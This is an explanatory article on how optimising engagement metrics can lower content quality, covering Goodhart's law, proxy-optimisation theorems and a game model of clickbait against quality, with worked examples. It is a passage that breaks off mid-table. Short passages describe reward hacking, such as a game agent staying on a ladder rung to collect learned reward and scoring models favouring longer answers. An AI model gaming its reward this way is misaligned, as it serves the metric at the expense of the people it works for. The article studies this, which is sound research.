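# How engagement-maximising agents can erode content quality on simulated platforms

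## Content platforms, engagement metrics and simulations of them

A content platform is a service such as YouTube, TikTok or X where many people publish videos, posts or articles and software selects what each visitor sees. The large platforms rank this material mainly by engagement, which is recorded user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Good work raises engagement, but so do clickbait titles and deliberate provocation, which usually take the creator much less effort. Researchers call these gaming tricks. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether an agent that maximises engagement lowers the quality of the available content. Quality here means the properties of content that benefit the user and take the creator effort, such as careful research or clear explanation. Much of this work uses simulated platforms because quality is hard to observe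 on real ones.

### The platform loop

Creators, who may be people or programs, supply a platform's content. A ranker selects a few items from this enormous stock to show each user. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced this process in the code that X released in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, scores each one with models that predict how the user will engage with it, removes posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. The platform then records whether the user clicks, watches, replies or scrolls past.

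The platform uses that record to train the ranker's next round of predictions, and creators see it as view counts and income, which they use to decide what to make next. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, model this as a single feedback system in which each party's output is an input to the others. They note that creators drift towards formats known to get engagement, often emotionally charged or sensational ones. Public debate tends to focus on whether ranked feeds change what viewers believe. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking has a separate effect on people who post, who learn from it what spreads and so gradually change the material available to everyone.

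The engagement record also depends partly on the ranker's earlier decisions. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) describes an experiment that randomised the positions of news articles in a list and the engagement counts displayed with them. Participants were more likely to choose an article that was higher in the list or had a larger count. A video with many clicks may therefore have received some of them because the ranker had placed it near the top.

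### One video, two ways to gain clicks

A creator might upload a ten-minute video called "How to adjust a bicycle brake". The ranker shows it to 1,000 users, and 40 click. The creator wants more clicks and has two options.

The creator of a video on fixing brakes can spend two days making a better version, with close-up shots and a method that also works on older brakes. Viewers who get their brakes working send the link to friends and recognise the channel the next time it appears. 60 of the next 1,000 users click. The creator can instead spend a minute retitling the existing video "Your brakes are about to fail", and 60 users in 1,000 also click.

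The platform's log now shows the same number of clicks for both versions, so a ranker that scores by clicks promotes them equally. The creator has learned that a minute of retitling attracts as many clicks as two days of work. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) assumes this imbalance in its model. For a user who would watch either way, raising engagement through gaming tricks always takes less effort than raising it through quality. Clickbait is a strategic choice because a creator must consider how far the tricks can go before users stop watching, and what rivals are doing.

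Measuring watch time would separate the two versions, at least for a while. Suppose viewers of the retitled video leave after 30 seconds, while viewers of the improved one stay for six minutes. Sixty clicks then bring 30 minutes of watch time for the retitled video and 360 for the improved one. YouTube made roughly this change. Before 2012 it optimised for click rate, but clickbait thumbnails spread across the site and the company moved to expected watch time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. But our creator could game watch time too, by promising the crucial step at the start and holding it back until the ninth minute.

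### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Clicks and watch time are proxy metrics, measurable quantities that an agent optimises in place of its actual goal. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether users are content and keep coming back, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, nobody has a good way to connect those goals to the choice of one post for one user at one moment. Platforms use engagement because it provides feedback on every such choice. In doing so, they assume that what users do shows what they want, although many users seem to regret the time they spend on the platforms, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*.

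Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once someone optimises it. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the ones for the measures the banks had picked had broken down the most. *The 1981 Budget* recounts that in Britain the link between inflation and the broad measure £M3 broke down before the end of the decade, while the link between narrow money and nominal income held.

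Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control. A reposted first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, whose scores increasingly measure the effort to raise them. Similarly, the bicycle video's click count now partly measures skill at writing alarming titles. The harm from optimising a metric varies, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) relates it to the statistical distribution of the gap between the metric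 and the goal.

### Where the maximising agent can sit

An engagement-maximising agent may be a person, a company or a program. How it can affect content quality depends on its position in the platform's feedback loop.

A ranker controls which content each user sees and in what order. It cannot edit the content, so it can affect what is made only through how creators respond to it. Most rankers in use estimate from past records how likely a user is to engage with each item, and show the likeliest items first. Researchers have also proposed reinforcement learning, in which a program takes an action, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts itself to make well-scored actions more likely. For a ranker, the action is to show a video, and the reward might be a click or the minutes watched over a whole visit. De Pasquale and colleagues describe these methods as promising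 but still largely experimental on real platforms.

A creator controls the content, including its subject, its title and the amount of work put into it, but doesn't directly control who sees it. Programs increasingly do the creator's work. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) describe a wave of explainer videos in the autumn of 2026 in which code written by a language model draws every frame. Their production team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video with motion graphics, and can now make three to five videos a day, with a person checking each one.

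The platform operator sets the terms for everybody else. It chooses the metric, the payments and the rules. X (2026), in the notes to its published ranking code, gives the score of a post as a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, and blocks and reports carry negative ones. The weights that X published in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weight for a reply was 5.0 in the weights X published in August 2026.

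Two hypothetical posts show what such a change can do. A quarrelsome post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while a well-made post has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like. Only replies and likes count in this example, and the weight of a like stays at 0.5.

| Weight of a reply | Score of the quarrelsome post | Score of the well-made post |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
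| 5.0 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

Both rows have the same posts and users, but the order is reversed, so creators who watch their view counts now have less reason to start arguments.

Operators choose weights with revenue in mind. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a video platform with more than 400 million daily users, where business goals determine the weights and aggregate engagement is the central business metric. Operators can also promote or demote a class of content directly. Hutchinson reported in October that YouTube would favour videos creators had made themselves and reduce the reach of accounts that collect other people's clips (*YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, 2026).

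One system may come to fill more than one of these roles. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company is working on merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Bekavac and Mayer quote this statement as a sign of where the industry is heading.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

"Falling quality" can mean that creators supply worse content, that users benefit less from what they consume, or that the metric carries less information about quality. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur alone.

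Zou and Xu offer a toy model, with invented parameters, in which the supply of videos gets worse but the most widely shown videos hardly change. Their platform tests each new video on a small trial audience and shows the better performers to larger ones. At the start, 5% of new videos are good. If extra mediocre uploads triple the total, the good share drops below 2%, but the videos that reach the largest audience are still almost all good because the trials continue to screen out mediocre ones.

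A ranking algorithm can reduce user welfare through its choice of posts, even if creators don't make their posts any worse. User welfare is the average benefit that users get from what they consume, minus the harm done by tricks that game the engagement metric. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examined Twitter's ranking and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

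The third outcome is that the trial result becomes a worse guide to quality. In another run of their model, Zou and Xu have the added videos designed to just pass the trial test. Total uploads triple as before, but only about 7% of the videos that reach the largest audience are good. Zou and Xu measure this change as a fall in mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity (here the trial result) reduces uncertainty about another (the true quality). Larger trial audiences would not fix the problem, because they would only give a more precise measurement of the wrong thing.

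A metric can be a poor guide to quality even when nobody games it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) summarises the MusicLab experiment, in which participants judged songs by unknown artists in lists ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that gained an early lead kept attracting attention, and the popularity of the same songs varied widely between identical settings. The experimenters had measured quality in a control condition, and it predicted popularity poorly.

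### Three ways to simulate a platform

The most abstract simulations consist of equations. The researcher writes down what creators gain from being recommended, what they lose by making an effort and how the ranker scores content, then solves for an equilibrium, a state in which no creator can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a simple case from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the ranker matches users to their favourite category and ignores quality. Working hard then wins a creator no extra viewers, so no creator makes the effort, and equilibrium quality collapses. Such a solution shows where incentives settle, but not how long creators would take to get there.

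Simulations with programmed users and creators advance in time steps, with each simulated person following written rules. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), a casual user publishes something with probability 0.05 at each step and an enthusiast with probability 0.20. Every user has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 that rises or falls depending on how well content matches their interests. Retention is defined as the share of users whose satisfaction is at least 0.2, whereas on a real platform it means whether users keep coming back over weeks or months.

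In the third kind, language models play the users, the creators or both. Because they write and respond to real text, they can produce tricks that no researcher thought to program, but they also add variation that is hard to control. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) uses YSocial, a simulator that can call on a language model to generate content and make users' decisions. The study turned the model off and gave the agents fixed probabilities to isolate the ranker's effect. Simulated users of either sort may not behave enough like people.

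All of these methods give the researcher a known quality variable, which platform data rarely contain. Immorlica and colleagues represent each piece of content by two numbers, one for quality and one for gaming tricks, and note that the quality number cannot always be identified from observable data on a real platform. Simulations can also specify other hidden quantities. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), a study of recommenders at Netflix, simulates 1,000 items and draws a true click rate for each from a skewed distribution with an average of just under 3%. The simulated ranker works from a noisy version of what users like, and the researchers can compare its choices with the true values. However, the researcher decides what quality means in a simulation, so readers need that definition to interpret any result about it.

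A simulation also lets researchers change the metric while holding other conditions fixed. Outsiders cannot do this on a real platform, and often cannot see the full metric. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the live parts of X's 2025 code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release did not include. Operators can experiment on their own users, but a common design, in which half the users get a new ranking, mostly misses how creators respond, which is Clementson's concern. Both halves still choose from one pool of content, and creators have little reason to change their work for a partial test. In a model, the researcher can change the metric for the whole platform and let every creator respond. Immorlica and colleagues compare three rules with the same creators, costs and users: rank by engagement, rank by quality, or recommend at random from whatever users would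 be willing to consume.

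## Why optimising an incomplete metric can reduce total value

Optimising a metric can reduce total value even if no creator games it. An agent with limited resources will shift them from whatever the metric leaves out to whatever it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this process mathematically and proved the conditions under which it must eventually reduce total value.

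### Many values and one limit

The model describes each state of the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), called attributes, which stand for things a system's designer cares about. The designer's utility U(s) is the total value of a state and rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

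The designer cannot write down all of U, because some attributes are hard to measure and nobody can list every attribute. The agent therefore gets a proxy metric that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run brings the proxy to its highest feasible value. The model assumes nothing else about how the agent works.

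One of the paper's examples is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality, meaning meaningful interactions between users (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum, and a limit on the sum of their squares represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen:

U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D

s_A² + s_B² + s_C² + s_D² ≤ 100

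This utility is the designer's total, which includes ad revenue as well as user welfare. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers in the example include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy but leave out diversity and well-being.

### The two theorems

The first theorem applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions. If the agent's path settles at a state s*, then

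s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k.

An agent that maximises an incomplete metric ends up pushing everything the metric omits to its floor. Suppose the agent had settled at the highest possible score while diversity, which the metric omits, was still above its floor. The agent could then lower diversity slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise ad revenue. This would raise the score, because the metric includes ad revenue but not diversity, so the earlier score could not have been the highest.

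A floor may be harmless, and the second theorem gives the conditions for a large loss. It concerns the states that are feasible and worth at least some amount u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set is compact for every u if and only if the following holds. For every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if bₖ < B, optimising the proxy eventually drives utility to u or lower.

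A compact set is closed and bounded, which here means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worth less than u. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns in every attribute guarantee this. Since u can be any number, the possible loss is unlimited, but only if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

### A path through the example

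These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let ad revenue and engagement quality both equal x, let diversity and well-being both equal y, and set every floor at zero. The limit becomes x² + y² ≤ 50. The platform starts with a chronological feed, which does well on diversity and well-being but earns little.

| State | x (measured) | y (unmeasured) | Proxy, 2x | Utility, 2x + 2y |
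|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls below its starting value because each unit of y given up gains less and less x. At the start, giving up a little y gains seven times as much x, which raises utility. At (5, 5) the exchange is one for one. At (7, 1) each unit of y gains only a seventh of a unit of x, but the agent keeps trading because losing y doesn't lower the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of the example shows the same pattern, and utility ended below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

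Utility cannot end below 14.1 here because the attributes have a floor of zero. The limit on the sum of squares fits the model's assumptions only down to that floor, since a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) uses a limit without that restriction, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with utility x + y and proxy x. With a floor of zero, the agent ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. If we lower the floor of y to −10, the agent gives up ten units of y to gain about 0.07 units of x, and utility falls to about −5.7.

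On a real platform, some attributes can fall further than others. The time a creator spends on research cannot fall below zero. Community well-being can deteriorate well past indifference into harassment, and its lower limit is much harder to identify.

Neth considers the second theorem too weak because it shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low. Neth also considers it too strong, because compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, and a metric can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Under this condition, the first theorem alone implies that full optimisation leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing.

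Neth also distinguishes two measures of the loss. Ideal proxy loss compares the final state with the best feasible one, which in the table gives 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. Actual proxy loss compares the final state with the start, which gives 16 − 14.1 = 1.9. A platform that started at (2, 2), with a utility of 8, would have the same ideal loss but would gain 6.1 over its starting point. A company can therefore see real improvement from optimising a metric even as doing so leads it away from a better feasible outcome.

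Adding the missing attributes to the metric does not remove the problem if their weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute the designer values but trade them off differently. They considered the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. For any state on the frontier that the designer values very little, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to that state. In the example above, optimising a proxy that gave diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight would end at a utility of 15.5, still below the start. The theorem establishes that such proxies exist, but does not show how likely a designer is to choose one.

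### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The model covers one way a metric can diverge from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together. The platform cases below are illustrations.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus random error, because selecting the highest scores also favours errors that raise the score. A brake-repair video may top the click ranking partly because its first thousand viewers happened to include many cyclists. If quality and luck follow bell curves of the same width, a video that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better in quality. Only an exact metric avoids this effect, but the top-scoring videos here are still better on average than the rest.

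Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions in which the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among people who watch for 20 to 60 minutes a day, longer viewing may go with greater satisfaction. A ranker that learns this pattern and pushes viewing to six hours is operating outside the range where the pattern was observed, and some of those viewers may be watching compulsively. The path in the table resembles this variant because proxy and utility rise together up to (5, 5) and then move in opposite directions.

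In causal Goodhart, the party using the metric breaks its link to the goal by intervening. For example, a platform that makes videos start automatically will record more views even though users have not chosen to watch more. The link can also break when a third factor had produced both the metric and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers written by a language model. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a platform that rewarded long videos could get padded ones.

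Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it according to whether the first party offers an incentive. The best-known case with an incentive is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A creator who retitles a brake video to earn more advertising money does something similar. A political campaign that receives no payment might still test its messages and post only those the ranker is likely to spread.

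In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a metric further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that long tails, where very large gaps between metric and goal are fairly common, favour the strong form. A platform is therefore at more risk when a few items score extremely well for bad reasons than when many items have small errors.

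### Stopping early

If utility rises before it falls, the agent could stop near the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Inside the solid, the agent moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a face, it can only slide along it, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

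Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, using small artificial environments that included grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They paired true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts, then increased the optimisation step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that an imperfect proxy is often safe to optimise fully, but because the rewards were random, the figure is not an estimate for recommenders.

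Their stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops as soon as

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin(θ) × the proxy's steepest slope.

In the worked example, the angle between utility and the proxy is 45 degrees. A designer who knew this and applied the rule would stop the agent at exactly (5, 5), the peak. A designer who assumed 60 degrees would stop it at about (3.5, 6.1), with a utility of 19.3. One who assumed 30 degrees would let it run past the peak to about (6.1, 3.5).

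In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could begin to fall. If θ is set too low, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent drops. A platform would have to estimate θ from a direct assessment of what users gain, such as expert judgement, but it uses a proxy because such assessments are hard to obtain.

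### When a metric rewards a means

A proxy can also go wrong by including something that has no value in itself. People often like something for what it leads to, and a metric built from their choices may treat that thing as the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a model with three states to show how harmful this can be.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, called the means, with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward and returns it to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and a goal worth 100, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average.

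Now suppose the metric is correct except that it assigns the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. By this metric, an agent that always moves on earns 0.99 per step, because it waits so long between visits to the goal, while an agent that stays at the means earns 1. Staying therefore scores higher, although its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this model. An error equal to 2% of the goal's value has reversed the result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, between a state's own reward and what it leads to has this effect once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

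The trap requires a valuable state that the agent can rarely revisit and a worthless stepping stone where it can stay. Both conditions held for an agent trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but its learned reward function rewarded it for being on the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar risk for an AI therapist, which earns nothing more from a patient once the patient is cured.

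Repair videos may carry the same risk. A viewer opens one as a means to an end, such as a working brake. A viewer whose brake works has no reason to look for another brake video for months, while one who is still confused may open five more that evening. A ranker rewarded for each video opened gets more reward from the confused viewer. This is an analogy, since Marklund and colleagues did not study recommenders.

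### Where the argument fails

The proof of the first theorem requires attributes to compete for resources, so that lowering one makes room for another. Accurate captions can increase watch time and help deaf viewers without reducing diversity, so a ranker that favours captioned videos may do no harm. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, points out that improvements without trade-offs tend to run out. Once a company has made all of them, it is on the Pareto frontier, where improving one measure must worsen another.

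Competition between x and y for a limited resource does not alone guarantee a loss of total value. Neth gives a case with the limit x + y ≤ 5, utility x + 2y and proxy y. The agent reduces x to its minimum, which also maximises utility because each unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice the utility. The model also leaves out that good work raises engagement on platforms, so an engagement metric partly rewards quality even though it does not measure it directly.

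Both theorems describe the long run and do not show how soon the decline begins. Weak optimisation can still be beneficial. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information about the true goal a proxy can carry, however tight, some proxy within that limit does better than the designer's starting point if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its initial behaviour. The theorem shows that, under mild conditions, a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it. On a platform, a ranker choosing from a fixed stock of posts can go no further than the most extreme post in it, but creators remove that restriction when they make new posts to suit the ranker.

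Finally, the designer can change the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the worked example, this is 1/(2sᵢ), which starts at 0.5 for the measured attributes and 0.07 for the others, so the proxy initially measures the right attributes. After (5, 5), the unmeasured attributes become the more sensitive ones, and the designer should switch the proxy to them. They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves utility near the current state, provided that the agent sacrifices omitted attributes only when this raises the proxy. If the agent can also hold the omitted attributes constant, a designer who repeatedly pairs the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy will reach the best feasible state.

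Neth objects that this remedy requires the designer to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest version is to stop optimising whenever things are getting worse and then look for a better metric. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to determine. The harm may appear long after the change that caused it, and a platform's users may become less satisfied for reasons unrelated to the ranker.

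## How competing creators divide effort between quality and gaming tricks

Immorlica and colleagues model content creation as a game in which each creator chooses how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into an item. Users tolerate a limited number of tricks, and they tolerate more in better content. Most of the game's unexpected results follow from this link between quality and tolerance.

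### The game

Two or more creators each make a single item, choosing its quality q and its amount of gaming g without seeing the others' choices. A user then arrives. Users may differ in how well they tolerate tricks, and creators know the mix of users but not which one will arrive. The ranker has this information about the user. It discards any item that would give the user less utility than leaving the platform, which is set at zero, and shows the item with the highest engagement among the rest, breaking ties at random. The user consumes that item, and its creator receives 1. Every creator's production cost is deducted from its payoff, whether or not its item is shown.

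The simplest version of the game uses straight lines throughout:

engagement = q + g

cost = q + γg, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

user utility = q − g/τ + α

The gaming cost γ is the effort a creator needs for a unit of tricks, relative to a unit of quality. The tolerance τ is high for users who hardly mind tricks. The baseline utility α is what a user gets from an item whose creator put no effort into either quality or tricks. Immorlica and colleagues use retweets as an example. Twitter's metric counted retweets with and without an added comment equally, so a writer could gain retweets by adding a few offensive words that provoke comments, or by spending hours checking facts.

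The general model allows nonlinear relationships. It still assumes that creators can raise engagement with less effort through tricks than through quality, and it requires that users like quality and dislike tricks.

The model simplifies clickbait by assuming that users can judge an item perfectly before they consume it, whereas a misleading title works because they can't. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge this, and for a platform that counts clicks they reinterpret the zero point as when a user quits. Creators also choose only once, so the model does not describe how quality changes over successive rounds.

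### Two creators and free tricks

Suppose two creators compete for identical users with τ = 1 and α = 1, and tricks take no effort (γ = 0). A user accepts any item whose level of tricks, g, is at most q + 1, where q is its quality. Because tricks raise engagement, each creator adds as many as the user will accept, so g = q + 1. Adding another unit of tricks then requires another unit of quality, so the creators compete on quality even though the ranker does not score quality itself.

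They cannot settle on a fixed level. If both chose a quality of 0.4, either could move to 0.41 and win every user. If both chose 1, each would spend as much as the whole prize and win it only half the time. The equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which creators choose at random according to fixed probabilities. For n creators and identical users, Immorlica and colleagues prove that the following is an equilibrium:

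P(a creator's gaming is at most g) = min(1, C(g))^(1/(n − 1))

Here C(g) is the minimum cost of an item that contains g units of tricks and that the user still accepts. With two creators, the exponent is 1. In the example, C(g) is zero up to g = 1 and g − 1 after that, so each creator's gaming is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and quality between 0 and 1. An item of quality q beats the rival's with probability q and costs q to make, so every choice in the range breaks even and no choice outside it makes a profit.

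The user sees the better of two random draws, which has an average quality of 2/3 and an average of 5/3 units of tricks. The tricks cancel the whole benefit of the quality and the baseline.

If the ranker ordered items by quality instead, tricks would not benefit a creator, so both creators would drop them and compete on quality exactly as before. If it chose at random from the acceptable items, no effort would benefit a creator, and users would receive only the baseline.

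| Ranking rule | Quality consumed | Gaming consumed | Engagement | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, γ = 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When gaming tricks take no effort, creators work as hard on quality under engagement ranking as under quality ranking, but users gain nothing because the tricks spoil the content. A researcher who measured only the effort behind the content would miss this problem, and one who measured only user welfare might wrongly conclude that the creators had been careless.

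When gaming tricks take no effort, more competition lowers the average quality of the content users consume. With n creators, that average is n/(2n − 1), which is 0.67 for two creators, 0.53 for ten and close to 0.5 for very many. Each extra creator reduces the others' chance of winning, so they all put in less effort.

The equilibrium above is the only one in which all creators follow the same strategy, provided that users are identical and tricks take some effort. In other equilibria, creators follow different strategies. With three creators, for instance, one may put no effort into its item while the other two compete as if the third did not exist.

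### Why costlier tricks can lower quality

In the table, creators turn away from quality when tricks take more effort. Raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts consumed quality from 0.67 to 0.14.

No creator will put more than 1 unit of effort, the value of winning, into quality and tricks combined. When tricks take no effort, the most ambitious item a creator would make has a quality of 1 and 2 units of tricks, and all the effort goes into quality. At γ = 0.5, the most ambitious item has a quality of 1/3 and 4/3 units of tricks, and tricks take two thirds of the effort. Creators still use tricks because half a unit of effort spent on them raises engagement as much as a whole unit spent on quality.

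Users accept up to one unit of tricks in an item with no quality, because the baseline utility makes up for it. When tricks were free, every creator used this full allowance. At γ = 0.5, a creator makes an item with no quality half the time, and puts less than one unit of tricks into it. Both creators do this in a quarter of cases, which leaves the user with an average utility of 1/3. Utility is zero in all other cases, so the overall average is 0.08, as shown in the table.

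For two creators with τ = 1 and α = 1, the general formulas are

consumed quality = (1 − γ)²(2 + γ) / (3(1 + γ))

user welfare = γ²/3

so quality falls and welfare rises all the way as γ approaches 1. Welfare never gets beyond 1/3, well short of the 1 that users receive from random recommendations.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that in the linear model, consumed quality falls as γ rises for any number of creators, if users are identical and α is above −1. Consumed quality matches what quality ranking would achieve only when γ is zero. It falls faster when users' tolerance, τ, is higher. Once γ × τ × α reaches 1, creators can put effort worth the whole prize into tricks before any user objects, and quality falls to zero. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, this happens when τ is 2.

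They conclude that platforms should publish their metrics. A creator who doesn't know the metric has to spend effort finding out how to game it, and publishing it would free that effort for quality. They suggest that Twitter's release of its algorithm in 2023 may have had this effect.

The recommendation makes sense only if quality matters more than user welfare. In the worked example, making tricks free raises quality fivefold, but it also raises gaming by more than half and reduces user welfare to zero. Publication might help for other reasons, but in this model, users like those in the example have no reason to want it.

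The model stops at γ = 1, where tricks and quality cost the same. If tricks cost more than quality, creators in the worked example would drop them altogether, because quality would be the less costly way to gain engagement. Consumed quality would jump to 0.67 and welfare to 1.67, just as under quality ranking. Making gaming somewhat harder may therefore lead to worse content than doing nothing, but making it hard enough gives the best outcome in the table. It is doubtful that any platform could raise the cost that far for a trick like an alarming title, which takes a minute to write.

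### Quality and gaming rise together

Clickbait and quality go together in this game. When users are identical and tricks take effort, any item in equilibrium with more gaming than another also has at least as much quality. This holds in both the general and linear models.

The proof rests on how a creator would reach a given level of engagement with the least effort. Tricks take less effort than quality, so the creator uses them until the user is about to refuse the item, and adds only enough quality to prevent that. An item with more tricks needs more quality to remain acceptable, so on this account the best brake-repair video on the site would also have one of the more alarming titles.

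If users differ, the pattern holds only among items aimed at the same kind of user. Suppose some users have a tolerance of 1 and others a tolerance of 2, with α = 1. An item with 1.5 units of tricks needs a quality of 0.5 to satisfy the first group. An item with 1.8 units aimed at the second group needs no quality. The second item has more tricks and lower quality, so the relationship across the whole platform could be weak or negative.

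It also depends on users noticing tricks and demanding something in return. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) describes a different kind of gaming, in a model where a platform tries out new creators and promotes those whose content gets enough successes in the trial. Suppose a creator can fake a pass with probability η, whatever the quality of the content. If genuine content would pass with probability P, the overall chance becomes

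(1 − η)P + η

and any improvement in quality counts for only 1 − η of what it did before. With η = 0.2, work that would have raised the chance of passing by ten percentage points raises it by eight. Gaming of this kind, such as buying fake views, weakens the incentive to do good work.

The same paper sketches an extension in which creators divide their effort between lasting improvements and tactics that raise early clicks, such as misleading thumbnails. It proposes that platforms either choose a trial measure that responds strongly to lasting improvements and weakly to these tactics, or combine the trial with checks on the content itself.

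### The test on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted relationship in real tweets. They used survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one, collected for the audit of Twitter's ranking reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They used readers' ratings of how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4, as a proxy for gaming, and the tweet's number of favourites as a proxy for quality.

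The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure whether tweets that rank higher on one scale also tend to rank higher on the other.

| Feed | All tweets | Political tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
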